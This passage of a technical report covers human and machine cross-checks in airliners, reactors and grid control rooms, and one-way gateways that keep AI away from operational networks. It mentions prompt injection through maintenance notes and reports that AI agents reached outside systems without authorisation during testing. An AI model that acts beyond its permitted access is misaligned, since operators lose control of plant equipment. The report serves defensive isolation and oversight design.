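or about 1 in 4,800. The monitor makes a miss about five times less likely, not a hundred times. Making the AI ten times more accurate would barely change the result, to about 1 in 5,000. Giving it a few sensors of its own, so that it shared only 10% of the protection system's misses, would improve it to about 1 in 9,200. A plant owner with a limited budget might therefore do better to buy sensors than a more capable model.

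Shared assumptions are harder to see. If developers train a monitor on a plant's past alarms, it may learn to ignore conditions that never triggered an alarm. If they train it on the simulator that engineers used to set the protection limits, an error in the simulator will affect both the monitor and the limits. The monitor would look diverse because neural networks are unlike relays, but it could still miss the same accident as the protection system.

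ONR worried about commands from the operators' screens that were valid in form but wrong. EDF and AREVA argued that interlocks and other safeguards would reject most of these or limit the damage to one division, but they found an exception, a grouped command that could affect all four divisions at once. An AI with access to those screens might send such a command, but an isolated monitor could not.

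Engineers would also find it hard to produce the kind of evidence for an AI that ONR wanted for the main protection system. Besides the 50,000 tests, EDF and AREVA planned to analyse the program's logic and check that the code running on the machines matched the source code. Engineers can test a neural network many times, but they cannot analyse its logic from its code in the same way, and retraining it would probably mean repeating the tests. This is a strong reason to keep AI out of a reactor's protective functions for now, but a much weaker reason to exclude an isolated monitor, provided that nobody uses the monitor to justify lowering the reliability required of the other systems.

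## Two people at the controls in airliners and reactors

Airlines and nuclear plants duplicate people as well as equipment. European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner, and US rules require several licensed operators on every reactor shift. As cockpits and control rooms became more automated, manufacturers began to ask whether machines could do enough of the second person's job to allow smaller crews. Europe's aviation regulator has so far rejected smaller crews for airliners, while the US nuclear regulator has approved one for a new type of reactor. Nearly all the automation in these cases is conventional rather than AI.

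### What the second pilot does

On an airliner one pilot is the *pilot flying*, who controls the flight path, usually through the autopilot. The other is the *pilot monitoring*, who watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and reads out checklists. The captain and the co-pilot often swap these roles from one flight to the next.

The two pilots of an airliner check each other with set phrases, known as call-outs. One pilot says a new altitude aloud when selecting it, and the other looks at the display and confirms it. If the speed drifts outside its limits, the pilot monitoring calls "speed", and the pilot flying has to answer and correct it. Many airlines also set a height on the approach, often 1,000 feet, by which the aircraft must be at the right speed and on the right path. If it isn't, the pilot monitoring calls for them to abandon the landing and try again.

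Under a common airline rule, if the pilot flying fails to respond to two calls in a row, the pilot monitoring says "I have control" and takes over. The rule spares a junior pilot from deciding, in a few seconds, whether a captain is unwell or merely busy.

The second pilot catches errors, shares the work, and can take over if the other pilot falls ill or means harm. A colleague asleep in a bunk behind the cockpit still gives some protection against illness, but catches no errors. The second pilot protects against malice only while both pilots are in the cockpit. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit during a break and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

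### Europe's study of one pilot in the cruise

In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. *Single-pilot operations* (SiPO) would have only one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a research project on whether either could be as safe as today's two-pilot flights. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers eMCO, and *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) covers SiPO.

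The researchers listed what can happen while an airliner is cruising, from a routine change of altitude to an engine fire, and asked how each would differ with the second pilot asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, tested fatigue, boredom and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested normal flight and equipment failures. The solo period lasted 150 minutes, including time for the resting pilot to wake up and get a briefing.

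Pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower while they were alone. It could become high during a complicated failure, though crews varied a lot. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited.

Staying alert was harder for the pilots. In a separate report on the A320 experiment, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) write that 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period and that several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

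In the experiments, one pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake wasn't corrected until the second pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. One error is little evidence of how often this would happen, but almost all the participants worried about the missing cross-check. Zon and Roelen conclude that an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but current technology cannot check every decision.

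Detecting a pilot's illness is another unsolved problem. In a 1971 experiment that Zon and Roelen cite, one pilot feigned subtle incapacitation, and the other took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, or 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen use this average as the standard for a machine, but they found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacity. Eye-tracking cameras can detect drowsiness, but they may struggle with sunglasses or changing light. Software that looks for illogical inputs has little to analyze during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but would usually notice a problem later than a colleague in the next seat, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

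The sleeping pilot is also slow to become useful after waking. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an emergency, but it had few participants. In the engine-fire test, the second pilot had been awake for almost three minutes and was back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test did not show what happens when a fire is the reason for waking the pilot. In the other experiment, most pilots found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time.

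If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask, and the resting pilot would first have to wake up and understand what was happening. A solo pilot would also have to stay in the seat for 150 minutes, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

Zon and Roelen conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots, which is a weaker claim than saying it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would replace the second pilot.

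### The dispute over smaller crews

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether single-pilot flights were feasible, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a plan, originally for launch by 2025, for long flights with one pilot in the cockpit most of the time. Supporters argue that very little happens during a cruise, that smaller crews would save money and ease a pilot shortage, and that crews have been shrinking for decades. In the 1950s, an airliner might have carried a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots.

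Earlier crew reductions support the case for going from two pilots to one less than they seem to, because they all left two pilots who could check each other. The savings are also uncertain. Zon and Roelen expected most of an airline's costs to stay the same under eMCO if the legal limits on pilots' working hours did not change.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation body that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. It doubts that the risks of flying with one pilot could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. The European study doesn't go that far, and leaves open whether better equipment could change its conclusion. Pilots' associations have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the study supports the associations' main objections to today's technology.

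Pilot fatigue may support both sides. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 7,200 pilots said they had dozed off at least once while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. If the figure is even roughly right, leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit is a serious risk, but the second pilot is also a less dependable safeguard than the rules assume. Supporters of eMCO could add that it would give pilots more chances to sleep properly, though Zon and Roelen could not say whether pilots would end up better rested.

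EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, the agency decided to develop "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness, for flights that still have two pilots. Any later case for smaller crews would have to be based on experience from those flights. This order is sensible because the second pilot can catch the new equipment's mistakes while the airline learns how often they occur. EASA is also working on requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

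The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recently ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

### Three operators for twelve small reactors

US rules require a single operating reactor to have at least four licensed people on site, including two senior operators. A senior operator must be in the control room, and a licensed operator must be at the controls of each fuelled reactor.

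Most shifts also have a *shift technical adviser*, an engineering expert who assesses the plant independently and advises the supervisor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced this role after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators misunderstood the state of the reactor. The NRC intended the role to be temporary but later decided that an independent second opinion was worth keeping.

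The American company NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. Under the usual rules, the plant could have needed 12 operators at the controls. NuScale first proposed a crew of six, then a crew of three with no technical adviser. The NRC approved the crew of three in May 2021, and NuScale (2021) published the *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* with the NRC's evaluation. At least two of the three must be senior operators, and one of those two acts as both shift manager and control room supervisor.

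The evidence came from three difficult scenarios that NuScale ran with crews in a simulator of all 12 reactors. The first ended in damage to a reactor core whatever the crew did. The second combined a severe event on one reactor with problems on another. In the third, one event affected every reactor, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

The crews completed every task except one administrative job, which they reasonably put aside to deal with a fault. Average workload ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100, depending on the operator's position. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration during a scenario. Scores for *situation awareness*, which measure how well operators understand what the plant is doing, ranged from 90% to 100%.

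These are good results, but the test was small and NuScale ran it. NRC staff did review video recordings of every trial. All three operators were in the control room from the start, whereas the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC accepted this difference because of the reactor's design. The safety systems need no action from operators in the accidents the plant's designers must plan for. Even in rarer accidents, only two human actions matter much, and one person can carry out both from the control room. A plant that uses the three-person plan has to keep these features.

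NuScale also had to account for the technical adviser's 32 tasks. Most duplicated work the supervisor already did, and the company reassigned or dropped the rest. The displays continuously show the state of each reactor's main safety functions, which replaces much of the adviser's monitoring. The second senior operator can give the supervisor another opinion, and the crew has time to telephone for help.

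The second senior operator is probably a less independent adviser than the engineer was, because he or she is also operating the plant. That may be acceptable for NuScale's reactors, where a crew that misreads an accident usually has time to correct itself. It would be much harder to justify for a system that depends on its operators acting promptly, such as the Ohio grid in 2003.

### Staffing in grid control rooms

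The North American grid has no equivalent of the two-pilot rule. NERC's standards require the people who operate the high-voltage grid in real time to hold a certificate but set no minimum number of operators per shift, so each company decides how many to have on duty.

Large control rooms usually divide the work among several desks, such as transmission and generation, under a shift supervisor. Small utilities may have only one operator at night. Colleagues at different desks can share work and step in if somebody falls ill, but they mostly watch different things, so they do not check one another's actions as continuously as two pilots do.

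The nearest equivalent to a pilot's call-out is *three-part communication*, which NERC's rules require for many spoken instructions. An operator tells someone to open a particular breaker, the listener repeats the instruction, and the operator confirms it. This catches a misheard breaker number, but not a decision to open the wrong breaker, because the listener only has to repeat what the operator said.

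A cockpit-style check might have helped in 2003, when MISO's analyst went to lunch without switching his state estimator's automatic trigger back on. If he had needed a colleague to confirm that the tool was running before he left, the colleague would probably have noticed that the trigger was off. Such a check takes a few seconds and requires no extra staff. A permanent second person is far more expensive, because filling one more post around the clock means hiring about five people.

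### How much a second check is worth

If two people each make a particular error once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, both will make it once in 10,000 times. But the errors of two people in the same room are rarely independent, because they have similar training, look at the same information and may trust each other too much.

Nuclear engineers often estimate the effect with a method called THERP, from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. It gives five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one equation:

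probability that the second check fails after the first has failed = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is how often the second person would err independently, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With both people erring once in 100 times, the results are:

| Level of dependence | a | Chance that the second fails too | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
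| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the second person fails with probability (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or 0.505. The probability that both people fail is therefore 0.01 × 0.505, or 0.00505, about 1 in 200. The second person catches only about half of the first person's errors, compared with 99% if the two were independent.

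Under high dependence, a more careful second person barely reduces the chance of a double error. Even if that person erred independently only once in 1,000 times, the chance would still be about 1 in 200. Reducing the dependence from high to low would lower the chance to 1 in 1,700. Shared faults had a similar effect in the EPR's equipment.

Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of a, which engineers have used unchanged for over 40 years. They tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, but each came from only one or two cases where both actions failed. Their early results also suggest that errors are more closely linked when both actions use the same area of the screen. They studied successive actions by one person, so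 this is only indirect evidence about two people sharing a display.

### Could software take the second seat?

Software can already catch some errors. An aircraft warns its crew if they try to take off with the flaps in the wrong position, and contingency analysis can warn a grid operator against opening a certain breaker. These checks work well when engineers can say in advance what a mistake looks like. Software doesn't get tired or defer to a senior captain, so in some ways it may be more independent than a colleague.

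Whether the operator and the software check each other independently depends on which goes first. An operator who chooses an action before the software checks it has decided without seeing the software's answer. If the software recommends an action first, the operator already knows its answer when deciding whether to approve, and automation bias could easily make that check highly dependent on the recommendation. For important decisions, operators could write down their choice before the recommendation appears, though this would take time.

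Software can also share the workload, much of it without controlling equipment. Zon and Roelen suggest that when an aircraft system fails, the aircraft should automatically send the details to the crew's performance calculator so that a pilot doesn't have to type them in. An advisory system could similarly collect readings or prepare a switching plan for a grid operator. It would help least in an unfamiliar emergency, when the operator may need time to work out whether its plan makes sense.

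Covering for an incapacitated operator is different because somebody or something has to take over. An aircraft with one conscious person on board needs automation that can control it directly until another pilot arrives, which an isolated monitor could not do. A grid usually allows more time and has other people who can take over. A simple device could ask a lone operator to press a button every few minutes, like the vigilance devices on trains, and call a colleague or a backup control centre if nobody responds. People would keep the authority to act, and the device would need no connection to the grid.

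A malicious operator is even harder to guard against, because software that could overrule the operator would have a great deal of power, and an intruder who took over the software could use that power. Requiring a second person to approve a few especially dangerous commands avoids this problem, but it means keeping a second person on shift or within reach.

A second operator, whether human or machine, needs a separate view of the system, as does an AI monitor at a reactor. Suppose a display gives a wrong reading that anyone would believe once in 1,000 times, and each of two people independently misreads a display once in 100 times. If they share a display, both will be wrong about 1 time in 900. If each has a separate display with its own sensors, and the displays fail independently, both will be wrong about 1 time in 8,300.

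Airliners normally give the captain and co-pilot airspeed readings from separate sensors, with a third set of instruments as a backup, so a fault in one set shows up as a disagreement between the readings. But false satellite-navigation signals can mislead both pilots at once, and Zon and Roelen list them among the hardest faults to detect. NuScale's control room has a safety display with two independent sets of sensors and screens. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the operators all relied on the same alarm system, so a second person at the same desk might well have agreed that nothing was wrong.

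## Guidance from nine security agencies on separating AI from control networks

An AI that checks on human operators needs live data from their equipment, and the connection that delivers the data may also let the AI, or an intruder, send commands. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise owners of critical infrastructure to send data out of the OT network to the AI, give the AI no permanent access to that network, and limit its ability to control equipment without a person's involvement.

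### What the agencies advise

The guidance mainly concerns machine learning, language models and AI agents (software that uses AI to act on its own), though owners can also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation. The guidance is voluntary, so binding duties have to come from laws such as the EU AI Act. BP, Cisco and several companies that sell security products for industrial networks contributed to the text.

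The agencies first tell owners to consider whether an established tool would do the job without AI. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in an OT environment, where safety means preventing physical harm. A language model can produce plausible but false information, and a safety decision may take effect before anyone checks it.

For AI in general, the agencies tell owners to "limit" active control without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may be too slow for the process. They don't prohibit it, and they expect some owners to let AI change control logic. In those cases, they recommend that certain events, such as a reading that crosses a safety threshold, bring in a person. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation, and they want owners to decide in advance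 how badly the AI must perform before that happens.

In its summary, NSA (2025) advises pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate" and putting a human in the loop for "critical decisions". The guidance sets no numerical limits and does not define which decisions are critical, so two utilities could both follow it and give AI very different amounts of authority. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable because the advice covers dams, wastewater plants and power grids, which differ greatly in how quickly they need a response. Technical standards don't fill the gap yet because, as the agencies note, current AI standards mostly suit office IT.

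### From the sensor to the operator's screen

The agencies' guidance describes the separation only in outline. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a 2026 guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, gives more detail. Together, the two documents suggest the following layout.

Suppose a sensor measures the oil temperature in a large transformer. The SCADA system collects the reading and shows it on the operator's console, as it would without any AI. It also stores the reading in a *historian*, a database of past measurements inside the OT network. A small program copies each new reading from the historian and sends it out through a one-way gateway. Engineers call this *push-based* data flow because a computer inside the OT network starts every transfer and nothing outside can request one.

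The reading arrives in a staging buffer, a temporary store in a separate zone between the OT network and the office network. Software there checks that the reading has the right format and a plausible value, and logs which systems later receive it. NCSC recommends keeping a copy of the historian in this zone. The AI can then search months of data without connecting to the original.

The AI compares the transformer's temperature with its load and the weather, predicts that it will overheat in 40 minutes, and recommends moving 50 MW to another transformer. The recommendation appears on a control-room screen on the AI's network. To act on it, the operator uses the SCADA console, a separate computer with no connection to the AI, to check the temperature and then send the commands.

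Operators may find the second screen a nuisance. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that displays tracking an AI's performance should ideally be part of the operators' existing screens. But those screens normally run inside the OT network, so information from an AI outside it would have to enter the network, and data would no longer flow only one way. Using two screens side by side keeps the separation, though operators have to retype some information.

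### How a one-way gateway works

A common type of one-way gateway sends data as pulses of light through a glass fibre, from a transmitter on the sending side to a detector on the receiving side. An ordinary link has a second transmitter and detector for the return direction. The gateway leaves these out, so no software on the receiving side can send anything back through it.

In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a gateway from two ordinary network converters and a fibre splitter, which cost about $70. The splitter sends some of the light to the receiving converter and some back to the sending converter's input, because the sending converter cannot set up a link unless it receives a signal. They covered the receiving converter's unused output with electrical tape.

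The harder problem is that most network software relies on replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, two computers must exchange messages to open a connection, which they could not do across a one-way gateway. The receiver must also acknowledge data as it arrives, or the sender tries again and eventually gives up. Even looking up the receiver's hardware address normally takes a request and a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter it by hand.

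The usual solution is to put a stand-in program on each side of the fibre. The one inside the OT network accepts data from the historian and returns the acknowledgements itself, as an ordinary receiver would. It then repackages the readings in a format that needs no reply and sends them through the fibre. The program on the far side rebuilds the data and provides it to the AI as the historian would. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) calls such software a "protocol breaker".

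Buyers should check whether a "data diode" includes the stand-in software, because two glossary entries from the US standards institute differ on this. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* counts the software as part of the device, while NIST's *Data Diode* treats the two terms as synonyms and mentions no software.

Stand-ins can also hide a failure. The historian gets its acknowledgement from the stand-in next to it, so its log can show a successful transfer even when the computer on the far side is switched off.

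The receiver also cannot request that lost data be resent. Story and den Besten found that with netcat, a simple program with no protection against losses, only 93.89% of transfers succeeded, so about 1 in 16 failed. Almost all the losses they measured in their own test program happened because the receiving software could not keep up. They found reliable settings for two other existing programs.

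Sending everything twice is one remedy, but Story and den Besten found that losses often come in clusters, so two copies sent back to back may well both be lost. Sending the copies some time apart should help, but the receiver may then have to wait for the second copy.

### Firewalls, air gaps and read-only accounts

| Arrangement | What stops the AI from sending commands | Live data for the AI? | How the protection can fail |
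|---|---|---|---|
| One-way gateway | The hardware has no return path | Yes | Someone adds another connection |
| Firewall | Software rules | Yes | A software flaw or a wrong rule opens a path |
| Air gap | There is no network connection | No | Someone plugs in an infected drive or makes a connection |
| Read-only account | Software permissions | Yes | Someone steals a more powerful account or sets the permissions wrongly |

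A firewall inspects traffic between networks and blocks whatever its rules forbid. An administrator can set it to allow only connections that start inside the OT network, which fits the advice on pushing data out. But replies still come back through each connection. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall can also change its rules, so firewalls need regular updates, whereas one-way gateways seldom need patching. NCSC accepts software rules as the simplest way to enforce one-way traffic, but suggests considering hardware for high-risk sites. With hardware, a configuration mistake cannot reopen the return path.

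In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached real outside systems without authorisation during testing. This is a reason not to rely on software alone to keep a capable AI away from equipment.

With an air gap, people have to carry data out on drives. SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, report that collecting energy data this way can cost thousands of dollars in travel and labour, and that the data may be six months old. An AI using data that old could help plan maintenance but could not warn an operator about an overload. The drives also give attackers a significant way in, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which US agencies published in April 2026.

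A read-only account lets the AI query OT systems without changing them. The connection still works in both directions, so only software permissions separate reading from writing. CISA's April guide says owners cannot enforce read-only remote access unless they also manage the accounts with greater powers. Even a request that changes no settings can cause trouble, because an ordinary network scan may knock an old device offline. A one-way gateway prevents the AI from sending such requests.

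### What isolation leaves open

The April guide applies *zero trust*, which means checking every request, wherever it comes from, on the assumption that an intruder has already got in. It still rates dividing a network into separate zones among the most effective protections, and lists data diodes among the tools for doing so. But it tells owners not to buy equipment whose security depends only on an air gap or on separate zones. This qualifies the December advice, because an intruder already inside the OT network can falsify data before it reaches the gateway.

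A gateway can pass false readings to the AI. An intruder or a broken sensor could make an overheating transformer look cool. According to the April guide, most OT networks can't authenticate messages. The guide recommends digital signatures, which show which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Signatures don't help if the sensor itself is wrong. To catch those errors, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors or their own senses.

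Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The gateway can pass maintenance notes as well as temperature readings, so the model could receive such instructions even though it has no connection back to the plant.

An operator who carries out every AI recommendation without checking it in effect restores the connection that the gateway removed. The December guidance suggests putting recommendations through the owner's existing process for approving changes. This would suit its fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. But if operators had only 30 minutes to deal with an overloaded line, a formal review could use up most of that time. It would be quicker to run the proposed change through the control room's contingency analysis, which works inside the OT network and does not depend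 on the AI.

Updates are another gap in the separation. An AI outside the OT network is easy to update but more exposed to attack. If the owner puts the AI on its own isolated network, staff have to carry in its updates as well. In either case, the historian and the control equipment stay behind the gateway and need occasional updates. For security software, the April guide recommends a staging server in the buffer zone that downloads updates and pushes them in. This is safer than letting each device contact its vendor, but it is still an inbound route. An OT network that the owner calls isolated may therefore have several such routes, and someone needs to keep a list of them.

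The gateway does not keep the plant's data secret either. Military and intelligence agencies often point gateways the other way, so data can enter a classified network but not leave it. A utility that sends data out does not get that protection. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a central collection of operating data could help an attacker plan a more precise attack. Network diagrams and control logic are especially sensitive because they stay useful for years. Owners can reduce the risk by sending the AI only the data it needs.

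Some AI may be inside the control network from the start, because vendors now build it into OT devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. The December guidance tells owners to ask whether such products can run on site without continuous internet access, and to keep the ability to switch off the AI features.

Owners may also face pressure to add a return path later. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of Purdue University's research reactor that runs alongside the real one and combines physics with machine learning. The paper distinguishes a *digital shadow*, which receives data automatically but sends nothing back, from a *digital twin*, which exchanges data both ways. Isolated nuclear sites typically use shadows, but the paper lists two-way communication as a requirement for a nuclear digital twin because the twin's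 output may support automated or autonomous control.

Many of the functions they want need only outgoing data. These include estimating conditions that no sensor measures, forecasting, and detecting anomalies. A plant could run all of them on data sent out through a one-way gateway, and an operator could still read the model's recommendations on a separate screen. The plant would mainly give up letting the model act automatically. After a few years of good forecasts, though, its managers might see the lack of a link back to the controls as a waste.

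An owner could add the link by installing a second gateway that points inwards. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", meaning a common solution that engineers should avoid, when software on the trusted side has to process whatever comes in. The two gateways then amount to a two-way connection. NCSC wants a written business case for every new connection, with a named senior person responsible for the risk. A determined owner could still approve one, but somebody would have to buy and install the equipment, which is harder to do unnoticed than changing a software setting.

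### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback is delay, but most of it comes from the operator rather than the gateway, which light crosses in far less than a thousandth of a second. In an invented example, SCADA takes up to 4 seconds to collect a reading, the staging buffer releases data every 10 seconds, and the AI needs 5 seconds to analyse them. The operator then takes 60 seconds to read and check the recommendation and 30 seconds to enter the commands. The whole process takes up to 109 seconds, of which the operator accounts for 90.

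A delay of 109 seconds is acceptable for an overload that operators have 30 minutes to correct, but it would have been too long in Spain in 2025, when operators had 57 seconds. Connecting the AI directly to SCADA would remove the 10-second wait at the buffer, but the process would still take 99 seconds. As long as a person has to approve each action, the gateway makes little difference to speed.

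If a reading looks odd, the AI also cannot request another one or fetch the event record from a relay. The operator has to do this, or the owner has to export more data from the start, which may be more than the gateway can carry. SERDP-ESTCP tested a low-cost gateway in a trial that its maker, Fend, helped to run. The trial found that some data-intensive projects might exceed the gateway's capacity and that others would need extra equipment to convert their data. The gateway did transfer data in several common formats and block attacks in the reverse direction.

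Vendors' engineers cannot repair equipment remotely through a one-way gateway. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, lists this among the technology's main limits. The engineers have to visit the site or use a separate connection that the owner must protect.

Story and den Besten report that some commercial gateways cost over $100,000, which they say may explain why gateways are used mostly in nuclear plants and classified government networks. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Securing DoD Control Systems and Infrastructure from Cyber Threats* says prices above $100,000 per connection are common, but it was promoting a presentation about Fend's cheaper device. According to SERDP-ESTCP, sending data continuously through Fend's gateway could cost less than one business trip to collect a drive. The $70 that Story and den Besten paid covered only parts, so a fair comparison would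 also have to include software, testing and support.

At $100,000 apiece, installing a gateway at each of 30 substations would cost $3 million. But a utility may need only one, at the control centre, because SCADA already collects the substations' readings there. The utility would still have to maintain the second historian, the staging buffer and the extra screen.

However, NCSC points out that during a cyberattack, a site with a one-way gateway may be able to cut its other outside connections and keep sending measurements out, so that people and software elsewhere can still follow what is happening. An intruder might have falsified those measurements, so NCSC advises temporary extra checks that they fall within the expected range.

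## AI assistants in grid control rooms that only advise

By late 2026 a few grid organisations were using AI assistants (advisory systems built on machine learning or a language model), and more were testing them. The safety case for all of them depends heavily on the person who approves their recommendations, so it matters how often that person would notice a bad one.

### What is in use and what is still research

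The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid. Under the name RC West, it is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, and it reviews requests to take generators and lines out of service for repair. According to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, it receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages.

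Khuhro is a senior executive at OATI, the company that built CAISO's assistant, Genie. The software divides the work among several AI agents, and reviewers keep the final decision. One agent writes a nightly report on the next day's outages, comparing requests with past ones and flagging anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the text it used, and a third monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. Khuhro says the system is in production and analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night.

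CAISO's own documents describe its use of AI more cautiously. Mainzer's *CEO report* (2025) announced a pilot in July 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that staff were then testing four agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false output. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot, and CAISO promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory. In May 2026, CAISO told utilities in *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) that RC West was testing an AI tool that monitors each area's capacity for the next day. Khuhro later described a similar capacity display as live.

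CAISO may have moved from testing to regular use in between, and Khuhro was summarising a talk by a CAISO speaker. But the claim that the tool is in production comes from the company that sells it. The eight minutes also cover only the computer's time, and Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 staff hours remain or how many problems the nightly report misses. When asked about missed events, the speakers on the same conference panel said they compare AI with older methods and keep people in the loop as a second line of defence. That defence is weaker if reviewers start from the AI's report and look hardest at whatever it flagged.

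GridOptions is a tool in the control room of a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). It suggests several plans for relieving congestion, which occurs when lines cannot carry all the power that market trades would send through them, and leaves control with the human operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts it among the first AI decision-support tools in such a control room and describes the use of these tools as still at an early stage. Offering several plans is better than recommending one because the operator has to compare them, though an operator in a hurry can still take the first.

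The other projects are further from daily use. eGridGPT, from the US laboratory NLR (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists possible uses, including working through 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes and handling 1,000 alarms an hour. These figures describe intended tasks and are not measured results.

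Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with Amazon Web Services on "neuro-symbolic" AI that combines learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of grid physics. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes plans to test it in PNNL's control-room facility. The developers hope it will help operators decide where to shut off power during wildfires or how to keep power flowing during a hurricane.

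The French grid operator RTE has connected language-model agents to the simulator it uses for grid studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a planning agent that breaks an engineer's request into steps and waits for the engineer to accept the plan before other agents run it. In early tests, some on RTE's full-size grid models, an agent completed an N-1 analysis. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often the agents get such studies right, and they see several problems to solve before operational use. For example, the simulator produces more results than a language model can take in at once, so the software has to filter them first and can remove something important.

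CAISO's assistant does most of its work the night before, and RTE's is for studies. If either makes a mistake, someone has time to find it. There is much less time when an assistant is used in live operation.

### One recommendation, from alarm to approval

An invented case shows how a recommendation could pass through a live assistant. It combines features of several of these projects.

A storm trips a line, and 60 alarms arrive within a minute. The assistant groups 57 of them under the tripped line and lists the other three separately, because the trip does not explain them. To do this, it needs a map of how the equipment is connected. A research tool called aLLarMa uses such a map to interpret alarms.

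The assistant then searches the utility's procedures and displays the passage on overloaded lines, so that the operator can check that it applies.

Next, the assistant proposes moving 100 MW of generation from plant P to plant Q, because line A is carrying 540 MW against a limit of 500 MW. Each megawatt moved takes 0.4 MW off line A, so the change should bring the line down to exactly 500 MW. But each megawatt moved also adds 0.3 MW to line B, which is already close to its limit. A power-flow simulation, which calculates the flow on every line, reveals this problem, and the assistant then tries moving the generation to plant R instead.

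| | Line A (limit 500 MW) | Line B (limit 400 MW) |
|---|---|---|
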